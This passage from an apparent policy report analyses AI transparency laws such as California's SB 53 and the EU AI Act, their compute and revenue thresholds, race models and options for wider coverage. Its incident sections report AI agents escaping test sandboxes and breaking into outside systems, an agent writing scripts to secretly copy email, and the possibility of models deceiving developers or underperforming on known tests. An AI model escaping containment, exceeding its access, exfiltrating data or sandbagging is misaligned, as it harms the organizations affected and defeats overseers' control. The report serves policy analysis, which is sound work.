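|---|---|---|---|
| Capability results | The public, in summary | Yes, after release | Mostly, after release |
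| Safeguards | The public, in summary | Partly; refusals trained into the model, but not a host's filters | Yes, as customers experience them |
| Training compute | The EU's AI Office; the state laws do not require it | A rough estimate, if the developer states the amount of training data | No |
| Security of unreleased weights | The public, in general terms | No | No |
| Risk from internal use | State officials, in confidence | No | No |
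| Incidents | Officials; the public sees yearly summaries | Only if someone affected speaks out | Only if someone affected speaks out |
| Internal warnings | Officials, if employees report them | No | No |

Capability reporting is the part of a mandate that outside testing can replace best, and for some purposes outside testing is better than a developer's own report. Of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index, 12 published results of capability tests, but only IBM and AI21 Labs provided the code and prompts needed to repeat them. No company disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. An independent tester can avoid such overlap by using private questions.

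A tester who has the weights can also retrain the model to find out what a determined attacker could get from it, as OpenAI did with its own open-weight models. The downloaded copy stays the same, so other testers can check the result months later. A company that sells access to its model may change the model between tests. Its filters may also block dangerous requests, so the tester can't tell whether the model lacks an ability or the filter hid it. CAISI could switch off such filters on closed models, but an ordinary customer cannot.

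Paid access is more useful for testing safeguards, because testers encounter the filters and account checks that protect the public version. Tests of an open-weight model show how readily it refuses requests in its original form. CAISI cautions that a user who runs the model privately can get around its safeguards, however well they perform in a test. A bank planning to install the model can therefore learn something from a good result, but officials can learn little from it about what criminals could do with the model.

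If more developers withhold how much text they trained a model on, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, outsiders will find it harder to tell which developers have passed a training compute threshold.

Incidents and internal warnings leave no trace in a model's weights. If a model deceives its developer during a test and nobody reports it, an outsider can at best reproduce the behaviour later, and won't learn that the developer had already seen it. Employees can tell a journalist or an official, but employees of a foreign laboratory may have no legal protection if they do. China's filing rules give its regulator some information about Chinese developers, mostly about content.

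When a company uses a model internally without releasing it, outsiders can examine the model only if the company agrees. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI #197* that OpenAI now allows at least some form of embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working within the company. They could learn much of what the confidential state summaries cover, and perhaps more, but a company that prefers secrecy is unlikely to invite them.

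**Example – What testers can learn from a download**

Suppose that in January 2027 two employees of a laboratory below the compute threshold warn their managers that a new model gives useful help with making a pathogen. The managers publish the weights in March anyway. By then the laboratory is using a stronger successor for its own research.

Government testers download the published model and find the dangerous ability within a few weeks. They can warn hospitals and companies that sell synthetic DNA, but they cannot recall the model. They also cannot learn about the January warnings, the managers' decision or the successor from the weights.

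By the March release, a large frontier developer in the same position would have had to publish a summary of any catastrophic risk assessment it had made under its framework. It would also have had to send California a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of the successor. California law would have protected the two employees if they had gone to the authorities. The testers would then have known what to look for in March, and officials might have known that a stronger model existed.

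## How far the case for transparency weakens when capability is widely held

Disclosure by a few companies is most useful when those companies are the only source of danger. Suppose only five developers have a model that could help cause a catastrophe, and all five are large frontier developers under the state laws. If fifteen other developers had the same capability and no duty to disclose anything, the five would publish the same documents, but those documents would concern a smaller part of the danger.

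### Coverage as a share of risk

A law that covers five developers out of twenty does not necessarily miss three quarters of the danger, because some developers are more dangerous than others. A better measure of *coverage* is the covered developers' share of total risk:

coverage = risk from covered developers ÷ risk from all developers

Risk here means the sum of each developer's yearly probability of causing a catastrophe. Nobody knows the real probabilities, so the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose every developer with the capability has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

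Five developers: 1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 4.9 percent

Twenty developers: 1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18.2 percent

If only the five covered developers have the capability, coverage is 100 percent. If twenty developers have it, the five covered ones contribute 5 of the 20 percentage points of risk, so coverage falls to 25 percent.

The leading companies may be riskier than the rest because they usually have the most capable models, run the most copies and connect them to the most other systems. Suppose a law covers five developers and leaves out 15. If each covered developer has a yearly risk of 10 percent and each uncovered one has 1 percent, the law covers 50 ÷ 65, or about 77 percent, of the total risk. But a small laboratory might be more dangerous than a large one because it tests less and guards its weights poorly. If each uncovered developer is twice as risky as each covered one, the law covers only about 14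 percent of the total risk.

Disclosure duties are still worth having when they cover only some developers. Suppose disclosure halves the risk at each covered developer, again starting from 1 percent each. If there are five developers, all covered, the yearly chance of a catastrophe falls from 4.9 to 2.5 percent. If there are twenty and only five are covered, it falls from 18.2 to 16.1 percent. The reduction is almost as large in the second case, about 2 percentage points, but it removes only about 11 percent of the risk instead of half. The case for making the five disclose is therefore nearly as strong, but there is much less reason to rely on their disclosure.

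Halving the risk is also a generous assumption. According to *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group ARI, California has no systematic way to verify that companies comply and relies on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions. Officials might therefore miss much of the risk even at 100 percent coverage.

### Warning time

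Disclosure can also help people prepare for a danger they cannot prevent. How long they have depends on two quantities:

warning time = capability lag − disclosure delay

The capability lag between the leader and developers the laws don't cover is three to eight months by most estimates from 2026. The disclosure delay is the time between the leader reaching a capability and someone else learning about it.

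| Source of the warning | Longest delay | Warning time with a 4-month lag | Warning time with an 8-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report to California | 15 days from discovery | About 3.5 months | About 7.5 months |
| Quarterly summary of risk from internal use | About 3 months | About 1 month | About 5 months |
| California's yearly public summary of incidents | About 12 months | None | None |

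The 15-day limit helps only if the new ability leads to a reportable incident that the developer notices quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model repository. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* dates the break-in to July 11–13 and OpenAI's detection of suspicious activity on its own systems to July 19. A similar delay of up to eight days would reduce the 3.5 months to a little over three.

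The warning also has to reach people who can use it. DWT's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that state officials may share the confidential incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. A hospital or software company would normally have to wait for one of these bodies to issue its own warning.

Whether three months' warning is enough depends on the defence. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that, once fixes were available, organizations took about 55 days to fix half of the critical software flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for the flaw behind the WannaCry attack, which disrupted English hospitals 59 days later because many computers still lacked the fix. A warning of 3.5 months would give most organizations time to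 install an existing fix, but one month would not. If the warning concerns a general ability to find flaws, defenders must find the flaws before they can fix them.

Other defences take much longer. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and British and American regulators first authorized vaccines about eleven months later, in December. That was a record, but it is longer than any warning time in the table. Legislation is slower still. Fifteen months passed between the veto of SB 1047 and the date SB 53 took effect.

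### When the leaders' disclosures warn about everyone

A law with low coverage can still give officials early warning if the leading companies are the first to encounter each new danger, as they have been so far with cyberattacks. Coverage of 25 percent could then provide nearly as much warning as coverage of 100 percent.

Different companies' models also tend to have the same weaknesses. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites research in which prompts that got past one language model's safeguards also worked on many others. A leading company that reports such a weakness therefore warns other developers about their own models.

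TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, written by an employee of the security company Forescout, similarly argues that the break-in at Hugging Face let the organizations involved identify weaknesses in their containment and access controls before criminals widely adopted similar techniques. The attack happened during a company's test, and the company later explained it in detail. That is a much better way to learn about a technique than from a criminal campaign.

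Transparency can still be useful once capability spreads, because the leading company's disclosures can give early warning of what a small laboratory's next model will probably be able to do. This works only if the leading company looks for the dangerous ability and describes it specifically enough for others to prepare. The warning also does not make the small laboratory test its model or secure its weights.

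The table compares the two situations for each of the four ways in which disclosure is meant to work.

| Effect of disclosure | Five covered developers | Five covered and fifteen uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Officials hear from every developer with the capability | Still works if a covered developer has the ability first and the lag is long enough |
| Pressure to keep commitments | Applies to every developer with the capability | Applies to 25 percent of the risk if all developers are equally risky |
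| Evidence for later policy | Describes every developer that matters, apart from what they fail to report | Describes large companies well and says little about the rest |
| Reassurance between rivals | Possible if the five believe one another | Each company still has fifteen rivals whose precautions it cannot see |

### Four threats

Disclosure keeps most of its value against loss of control inside a leading laboratory, because the danger arises at a company that has to report. The fifteen other developers have little effect on whether a large company supervises its own agents. That company must still follow its framework and summarize its assessments of internal risk for officials, and its reports are still good evidence about similar laboratories. The only loss is that the reports are less reassuring, since the company may supervise its models less carefully if it fears being overtaken.

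A narrow definition of a reportable incident can cause more trouble here than low coverage. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said that the agents in the July incident also took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure, according to Hindustan Times. But California's SB 53 counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover the OpenAI hack, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, considers this a mistake.

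OpenAI has also asked for a stronger law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal that developers should have to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. The law covered the company, and transparency suits this kind of threat unusually well, yet the law did not require a report.

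When a criminal downloads an open-weight model, early warning is the main benefit that transparency still offers. Covered companies can keep every promise in their frameworks without affecting what the criminal does, and reassurance between companies is irrelevant. Their reports give some evidence of what a downloaded model might be able to do, but none of who is using it. Government testers can fill part of this gap by examining the model after its release.

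Discussing a proposed federal law in *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi argues that a bill cannot deal with catastrophic risks if it lets anyone publish any open model, whatever the government decides. This is right about prevention, because disclosure cannot remove a published model from circulation, but it is too strong if dealing with a risk includes defending against it. With a few months' notice, a software company can repair flaws that a downloaded model would otherwise exploit. The argument is more convincing for biological weapons, where defences take longer to build.

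*Accidents among many developers.* Here the value of partial reporting depends on how often the accident happens. Suppose a type of accident is equally likely at all twenty developers and only the five covered ones report it. The chance that at least one of the first n accidents leads to a report is:

1 − 0.75^n

The chance that at least one accident has been reported is 25 percent after the first accident, 76 percent after five and 90 percent after eight. Partial reporting therefore soon reveals a common fault, such as a badly isolated test environment. It works poorly for rare accidents so serious that even one is too many.

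Covered developers may not report everything either. *The California Report* cites evidence that compliance can be low even where reporting is mandatory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. If the five report only half of their accidents, the chance that at least one of five accidents is reported falls from 76 to 49 percent. *The California Report* suggests that reporting systems work better when the people who report benefit from fixing the problem or have some protection from punishment. In American aviation, for example, NASA collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the regulator.

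Early warning and evidence for policy are therefore still somewhat useful against accidents. Pressure to follow a framework reduces accidents only at companies that have one. Small laboratories may also have different kinds of accidents from large ones, and if so, those accidents would never appear in the large laboratories' reports.

Reassurance matters most against the threat of a race, and it is also the effect of transparency that extra developers weaken most. *The California Report* says that publishing and verifying safety measures can create a "race to the top", because a company that lowers its standards would attract attention. This is plausible for five companies that compete for the same cautious customers. If fifteen others publish nothing, a covered company cannot tell whether they are being careful, and can cite them as a reason to hurry. Early warning and evidence can still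 help officials see that standards are falling, at least among the companies that report.

### Models in which information makes a race more dangerous

Some theorists doubt that openness helps in a race even when everyone takes part. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to create the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its AI then works safely with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

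A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for *enmity*. If enmity is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that suits it best given what the others choose.

In the simplest case, the teams know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety level s by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also adds to the danger in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one case in n if there are n teams. The gain and the loss balance when:

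s = μ ÷ (e × n)

The safety level therefore falls as enmity or the number of teams increases. It rises with μ, because a team gains little by skimping on safety when capability largely decides the winner.

If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams can be careful, while weak ones take risks. If all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends on the gap between the two best teams. It equals that gap divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader with a close rival takes almost no precautions.

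The table applies the paper's formulas to five and twenty teams. The values of e and μ are chosen for illustration.

| What the teams know | 5 teams (e = 1, μ = 4) | 20 teams (e = 1, μ = 4) | 5 teams (e = 0.5, μ = 1) | 20 teams (e = 0.5, μ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 20% | 80% | 60% | 90% |
| Only their own | 33% | 81% | 72% | 91% |
| Everyone's | 45% | 81% | 67% | 90% |

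Among five very hostile teams, making all capabilities public more than doubles the risk of disaster compared with complete ignorance. When the teams are less hostile and μ is smaller, public knowledge is slightly safer than private knowledge but still more dangerous than ignorance. With twenty teams, the risk is so high in every case that information makes almost no difference.

Adding teams to the race can reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and μ is large. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

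Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed an important assumption. In the earlier model the highest score always wins, whereas in theirs two states compete and luck plays a part. If a state's performance, meaning its capability minus its safety level, is ahead by an amount d, its chance of winning is:

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × d))

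The number m measures how *decisive* the race is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning when m is 1, 73 percent when m is 10 and 99 percent when m is 50. If small leads bring little advantage, states have less reason to give up safety for them.

With this change, public information is more dangerous than private information only when the race is highly decisive. For one set of values with strong enmity, the two are equally risky when decisiveness, m, is about 6. Below that, public information is safer because a state that learns it is far behind has less reason to take risks. Above it, public information is more dangerous because two states that learn they are close both cut their precautions.

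Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4, so accurate information might have prevented some of the build-up. By contrast, the public launch of the Sputnik satellite led the United States to speed up because it showed that the Soviet Union was closer to success than the United States had thought. Both cases fit the theory, but they don't test it because they were chosen as illustrations.

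Another version of the model, in which overall safety depends on the loser's precautions as well as the winner's, is closer to a world where many developers can cause a catastrophe. Each state then has less reason to be careful, because it bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. If neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, enmity is 0.9 and both states' precautions count equally, each chooses a safety level about 45 percent lower than if only the winner's mattered, unless complete safety was already worthwhile. Publishing five companies' safety frameworks would not correct this incentive at the other fifteen.

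These results concern information about capability, so they apply only partly to the transparency laws, which mainly require companies to describe their precautions. Rivals can also learn about a released model's capability by using it. Information about unreleased models could do more harm in a close race, but the laws have developers report most of it to officials in confidence. The results therefore give a reason to keep that information confidential, but little reason to object to published safety frameworks.

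The models also leave out agreements, which can require openness. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build trust and reach an agreement. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the weaker competitor gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Two rivals can sometimes sustain such a pact without outside enforcement, but twenty developers in several countries would find it much harder to agree, and each would have to know that the others were complying.

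It is also unclear how decisive the AI race is. Open-weight developers have repeatedly caught up within months, which suggests a small lead does not last. But a company that expects AI to speed up its own research may believe a lead of a few weeks could become permanent. It would then act as if the race were highly decisive, even if that belief was wrong.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* models when competing states will use a technology they have not yet learned to make safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the weaker state is not very capable, that state uses the risky technology only if it catches up. This would be reassuring if the leaders had a long head start, but it is less so when they are only a few months ahead.

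### When the least cautious developer decides

Having more developers can increase the danger even if nobody is racing and everyone means well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. Each member judges separately whether the action would do more good than harm, and some judge wrongly. The action goes ahead if even one member approves, so the most optimistic judgement decides the outcome.

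Publishing the weights of a dangerous model is an action of this kind, because one release is enough to give everyone access. Suppose that releasing a certain model would be harmful, and that each developer able to release an equivalent one has a 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one releases it is:

Five developers: 1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 23 percent

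Twenty developers: 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64 percent

Transparency can help here even without full coverage. If the covered developers publish good evidence that such a model is dangerous, the others may judge their own models better. If this lowered each developer's chance of error to 2 percent, the risk of a release by one of twenty would fall from 64 to 33 percent. Uncovered developers would contribute to this reduction by reading what others published.

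But the calculation assumes that a developer releases a dangerous model only by mistake. Published evidence would not stop a developer that understood the danger but chose to release the model anyway, for commercial or political reasons. The developers' mistakes may also be related, for example because they all rely on the same flawed test. The number of developers then matters less, but a single error could mislead all of them at once.

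### The incidents of 2026 as evidence

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google were involved in most of the publicly known cases in 2026 in which AI agents under test reached outside systems. The covered companies may carry most of the risk, as in the example with 77 percent coverage. They may also be more likely than others to tell the public when something goes wrong.

Some facts support the first explanation. The leading companies build the most capable agents and test them on difficult cyberattacks, which creates opportunities for an escape. TechRadar describes three incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorized access to real organizations. In some of the year's cases, models exploited flaws to get around their isolation. In others, a configuration error left internet access open, and the models had been told they were in a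 simulation. A laboratory that never tests its models for such skills will not have this type of accident, though its customers may discover the skills later.

The evidence for the second explanation is just as good. The large companies employ staff to look for misconduct by their models, and journalists and regulators ask them about it. They also publish minor cases. On November 18, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, although it never ran them. An outsider could not have discovered this, and a laboratory less interested in safety might not have noticed it.

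A count of publicly known incidents can misrepresent where incidents occur. Suppose twenty developers each have two incidents in a year. The five covered by a transparency law publish 80 percent of theirs, and the other fifteen publish 10 percent. The public then hears of eight incidents at covered developers and three at the others, so covered developers account for 73 percent of the known incidents but only 25 percent of the actual ones.

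Several cases may also share a cause. Centers (2026) reports in *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies*, an article on the news site Blaze Media, that a company called Irregular builds simulated networks where AI developers can test their models as hackers. In the summer of 2026, some of these networks were connected to the real internet. Centers links the problem to models being tested for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and criticizes Irregular for not revealing how extensive the problem was.

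If this account is right, one contractor's mistake contributed to similar accidents at three developers, so the accidents are weaker evidence about the developers themselves. A shared cause would also cast doubt on the assumption that risks at different developers are independent. The state laws do not require a testing contractor to report such a mistake unless the contractor is also a frontier developer.

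One case shows that agents can also escape from people outside the leading companies. WorkOS, which sells software tools to other companies, said in November that an AI agent had taken customer records from an internal sales tool. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026) reports that a security researcher had been running tests with ARTEX, an AI system for finding weaknesses in computer networks, and that the researcher said the agent had left its isolated environment. Bot Mutiny also reports that attackers, including a group linked to China and a hacker who targeted South Korean banks, have used ARTEX.

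The WorkOS agent first entered the tool on October 25 and took records in bulk on October 30, when the company noticed an unusual number of queries. WorkOS disclosed the break-in on November 2, eight days after the first access, and gave the researcher's explanation on November 6. This happened without any AI developer having to report anything, but it depended on WorkOS noticing the intrusion and the researcher coming forward. Ziosi and colleagues expect incidents to become more frequent and more serious as models improve. If a victim notices nothing, a similar escape from a laboratory the laws don't cover may never enter the public record.

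## Ways to widen coverage and what they cost

Legislators could cover more of the danger by changing what triggers a developer's duties, or by giving duties to the companies that host, modify or buy models. Ideally, a trigger would closely track danger, be predictable for developers and be verifiable by officials. Every current proposal falls short on at least one of these points.

### A lower compute threshold

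The simplest change would be to lower the American threshold from 10^26 operations to the European 10^25. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the think tank CSIS, finds that EU rules cover more models than any American state law, and the lower threshold helps explain why. On the earlier estimates, the change would add Cursor's Composer models and probably Kimi K3, and might add DeepSeek V4 Pro. Kumar and Manning's forecast implies that by the end of 2028 about twice as many models will exceed 10^25 operations as 10^26.

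If the revenue threshold stayed at $500 million, many of the newly covered developers would have to produce only the basic transparency report and incident reports. Alibaba would also have to publish a safety framework once it passed the new compute threshold, but Z.ai would not because its revenue is still too low.

Removing the revenue threshold as well would raise costs for small companies. At the chip price assumed earlier, a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million. If the heavier duties cost $3 million a year, they would equal about a fifth of the cost of that run, compared with 2 percent for a run of 10^26 operations. Efficiency gains would also undo a tenfold cut in the compute threshold within about 1.3 to 2.1 years.

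*The California Report* suggests using compute only as a first filter. A developer above 10^25 operations might have to file a one-page statement of its compute and any tests for dangerous abilities, and officials could then decide who should do more. Officials would still depend on the developer's own compute figure.

Extending incident reporting would be less burdensome. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 53 encourages but does not require frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller foundation models. A legislature could make those reports mandatory and extend the duty to developers below the threshold, who would have little to do unless an incident occurred.

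### A threshold that moves with the best model

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems that perform no more than a year behind the state of the art. The paper proposes independent audits, but a disclosure law could use the same definition. Most estimates put the best open-weight models three to eight months behind, so the law would cover their developers. In May 2026 Z.ai's best model scored a tenth of a point below GPT-5, which was then less than ten months old, so all seven developers in the earlier table would probably have been covered.

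A moving threshold would also keep the regulator's workload fairly steady, because the number of developers near the frontier has changed much less than the number above a fixed level of ability.

Under this proposal, the companies closest to the state of the art would face stricter audits. Brundage and colleagues recommend a first level of assurance for frontier AI in general, at which auditors mostly examine a particular system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. For the leading companies, they recommend a second level, at which auditors see more confidential material and examine the company as a whole. They describe two higher levels as not yet feasible.

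A public body would have to choose an index and announce which scores count as frontier. The choice of index matters because GLM-5.2 was three to seven months behind, depending on the test. A developer also could not know before training whether its model would qualify, since that depends on what competitors release in the meantime. A grace period after each announcement would make this uncertainty easier to manage.

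The more serious objection is that a dangerous ability is still dangerous a year after it first appears. If a model first gives useful help with a biological weapon in January 2027, a developer whose model reaches the same level in March 2028 could fall outside the law. Legislators could prevent this by also covering any model with a specified dangerous ability.

### Measured capability and the European power to designate

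A capability trigger would apply to any developer whose model can do a specified dangerous thing, regardless of the developer's size, country or compute. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a federal bill called the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act defines its subject partly by abilities such as accelerating AI research and entering secured systems without authorization. A disclosure law could set a lower bar, such as completing a simulated attack on a company network.

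Test results vary by chance, so the rule would have to specify how many attempts a model gets. Kimi K3 completed the 32-step simulated attack once in ten runs. If its true success rate is 10 percent, the chance that ten runs produce no success at all is:

0.9^10 ≈ 35 percent

A rule that required one success in ten runs would therefore miss this model about a third of the time. With fifty runs, it would miss the model about 0.5 percent of the time. UK AISI estimated a cost of $46 per attempt for GLM-5.2. At that rate, fifty runs would cost about $2,300, not counting the testers' time. Comparable tests for biology would cost far more.

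Developers could also train a model to do badly on tests they know about, so officials would need to keep some tests private. If each developer had to do its own testing, small companies would pay a lot just to find out whether the law applied to them. Officials can avoid that by testing models themselves and notifying the developers they decide to cover.

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission designate a general-purpose model trained with less than 10^25 FLOPs as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Besides the factors described earlier, it considers how autonomously the model can act, which tools the model can use and how many people use it.

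The developer of a designated model must meet all the duties for systemic-risk models, even if the weights are open. It must wait six months after the decision before asking for a reassessment. The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models, so other governments and customers could see which models it considers most serious.

If the Commission designated a model like DeepSeek V4 Pro, it would not need to settle whether training took slightly more or less than 10^25 operations. The main objections are that the Commission acts on one model at a time, often after people have downloaded the weights, and that its decisions could become part of trade disputes. Published criteria and a right of appeal reduce the second risk. Even a late designation can secure risk assessments and incident reports while the developer continues to update the model, although a newly trained successor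 might need its own decision.

### Research spending and regulation of the company

In July 2025, Anthropic suggested covering companies with revenue of around $100 million or yearly research or capital spending of around $1 billion. Its June 2026 framework, described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), would cover developers of very large models if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion.

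The spending test would add some well-funded laboratories with few customers, but the $1 billion minimum is high, enough to buy the compute for about seven training runs at the 10^26 threshold. A start-up that had raised $3 billion could spend $900 million a year for more than three years without meeting the test. The revenue test is also narrower than California's because it counts only income from AI. A bank that trained a frontier model for its own use would easily meet California's test but might not meet this one.

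In an essay for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that rules should apply to a company based on a characteristic such as its yearly spending on AI research or compute, and should often cover its procedures and activities instead of the properties of each model. They would still keep some rules for particular models and uses. Their approach suits dangers that arise before release, since a company could have duties as soon as its spending passed the threshold, even if it had deployed nothing.

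Officials could check spending against audited accounts. American companies that claim the federal research tax credit already document many of these costs, though not separately for AI.

The main weakness of a spending test is that some capable models are cheap to train. At the price assumed earlier, pretraining DeepSeek V4 Pro took about $13 million of compute. Z.ai reported in its stock listing prospectus that it spent about 2.2 billion yuan ($300 million) on research in 2024, roughly seven times its revenue but less than a third of Anthropic's proposed limit. A limit of $100 million would cover Z.ai and almost anyone who trained a model above 10^26 operations, but not a small team that modified someone else's weights.

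**Example – Three developers with equally dangerous models**

Suppose that in 2028 three developers release models that match the best of six months earlier and can carry out the same serious cyberattack.

- An American start-up used 2 × 10^26 operations and spends $1.2 billion a year on research, but has almost no revenue.
- A Chinese laboratory used 2 × 10^25 operations, spends $300 million on research and has $150 million in revenue. It publishes its weights.
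- A five-person company used 10^23 operations to retrain the Chinese model and sells access to the result.

The table shows who would owe the heavier duties under each trigger.

| Trigger for the heavier duties | American start-up | Chinese laboratory | Five-person company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current state laws | No | No | No |
| 10^25 operations and revenue above $500 million | No | No | No |
| 10^25 operations, no revenue test | Yes | Yes | No, unless the original model's compute counts |
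| 10^26 operations and research spending above $1 billion | Yes | No | No |
| No more than a year behind the best model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dangerous capability in official tests | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the last two triggers cover all three. They are also the hardest for the five-person company to comply with.

### Duties for cloud companies, repositories, hosts and modifiers

Other companies handle a model after its developer has trained it, and some of them are much easier for an American or European official to reach than the developer.

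California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required cloud companies to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model. The Carnegie Endowment article by Singer and Phillips-Robins lists this requirement among critics' reasons for opposing the bill. The requirement could have revealed developers that passed the threshold without disclosing it, though it would not have extended disclosure duties to any new developers. American export policy also gives cloud companies more reason to know their customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on November 16 the Commerce Department issued a rule aimed at Chinese developers that rent restricted chips in overseas data centres.

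Customers reasonably object to having their business plans reported to the government. A high reporting threshold would protect most of them, since very few spend $14 million on a single training project. A developer could still avoid the check by using its own data centre or splitting the work among several providers.

A law could bar large repositories from hosting a leading model until its developer had filled in a short form giving the training compute, any model it was built from and any tests for dangerous abilities. This would put pressure on foreign developers through an American company, Hugging Face. The repository could check that the form was complete but not that it was true. Hugging Face hosts 2.5 million public models, so the rule would have to be limited to those that officials named or that reached a high number of downloads. A demanding form might also lead Chinese developers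 to move to repositories in China, leaving Americans with less information than before.

A law could require companies that sell access to an open-weight model to publish a risk summary for the version they offer and report serious incidents once they have more than a certain number of customers. These hosts can monitor their customers, and state officials could enforce the duty within their own jurisdiction. Hosts may object that they did not train the model and would all have to repeat the same expensive tests, but they could share one assessment or rely on a government's. The duty fits Slater's principle that obligations should follow what an actor knows and controls. It would not affect a criminal who rents a server and runs the model privately.

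*Makers of substantial derivatives.* A law could cover anyone who modifies a model using more than a fixed amount of compute. Unlike the threshold in the EU's one-third rule, this one would not rise with the size of the original model. A threshold of 10^24 operations, or about $1.4 million of compute, would cover both of Cursor's Composer models but spare nearly all the hobbyists who publish small modifications. The law could require modifiers above the threshold to publish their own test results and explain how they changed the safeguards. It could also require every commercial modifier to name the original model, which costs almost nothing. But removing safeguards alone takes so little compute that no practical threshold would cover it, so officials would have to find such models through testing.

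### Public purchasing, public testing and shared reports

Governments can also ask for information as customers. Brundage and colleagues recommend requiring independent audits for public contracts, with stronger requirements in areas such as health and defence. The requirement could apply to any developer or host that wants to sell to an agency, including those below the compute and revenue thresholds, and the agency could check the audit before signing. It would not affect a laboratory that sells nothing or a foreign developer that does not want government customers. A small company might lose contracts because it cannot afford an audit, so agencies could pay for the first one.

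Publicly funded testing does not require the developer's cooperation, at least for open-weight models. CAISI and UK AISI could test every model that exceeds a set number of downloads or a set score on a public index. Computing costs are modest for a government, but skilled testers are scarce, especially in biology. Developers may complain that an official test misrepresents their model. Testers can respond by publishing their methods and letting the developer comment before the results are released.

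California could supply computing power for this work through CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant partly for safety testing, which SB 53 set up a group to plan. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the governor's advisers suggest paying for the cluster with a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors.

Governments could also share the reports they already receive. Because the European threshold is lower, the AI Office may hold risk assessments and incident reports for models that no American state law covers. The AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have agreed to protect it. Such an agreement would add no work for small developers. Companies might write less candid reports if they expected more governments to read them, so the agreement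 would need strict limits on who can see the details and how they can use them.

### Who can move the thresholds

Any threshold needs someone who can change it. Institute for Law and AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a comment on the draft of *The California Report*, supports thresholds but warns that efficiency gains and distillation can make numerical ones obsolete. The final report advises policymakers to make sure they can replace the metric as well as update its value.

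An earlier version of SB 53 followed this advice by letting the attorney general adjust the bill's scope, according to a California Legislature analysis. Legislators replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, the first due by January 1, 2027.

Leaving the decision to elected legislators has advantages, because a change in scope can impose large costs and an attorney general may have political reasons to pursue particular companies. But legislating is slow, because new California laws usually take effect on the January 1 after they pass. A recommendation from January 2027 might not change the threshold until January 2028, and in that year the compute needed for a given ability could fall to between a third and a sixth of its earlier level. Local governments can't act sooner because the final bill bars them from regulating frontier models.

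The European Commission can update its 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. This is faster than passing a new law and still gives elected politicians a veto. A state could similarly let an agency change the threshold unless the legislature objected within 90 days.

Ziosi and colleagues say that California's early decisions, including which companies to cover, will shape how the state manages risk for years. They also want the state to build its capacity to evaluate models and to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

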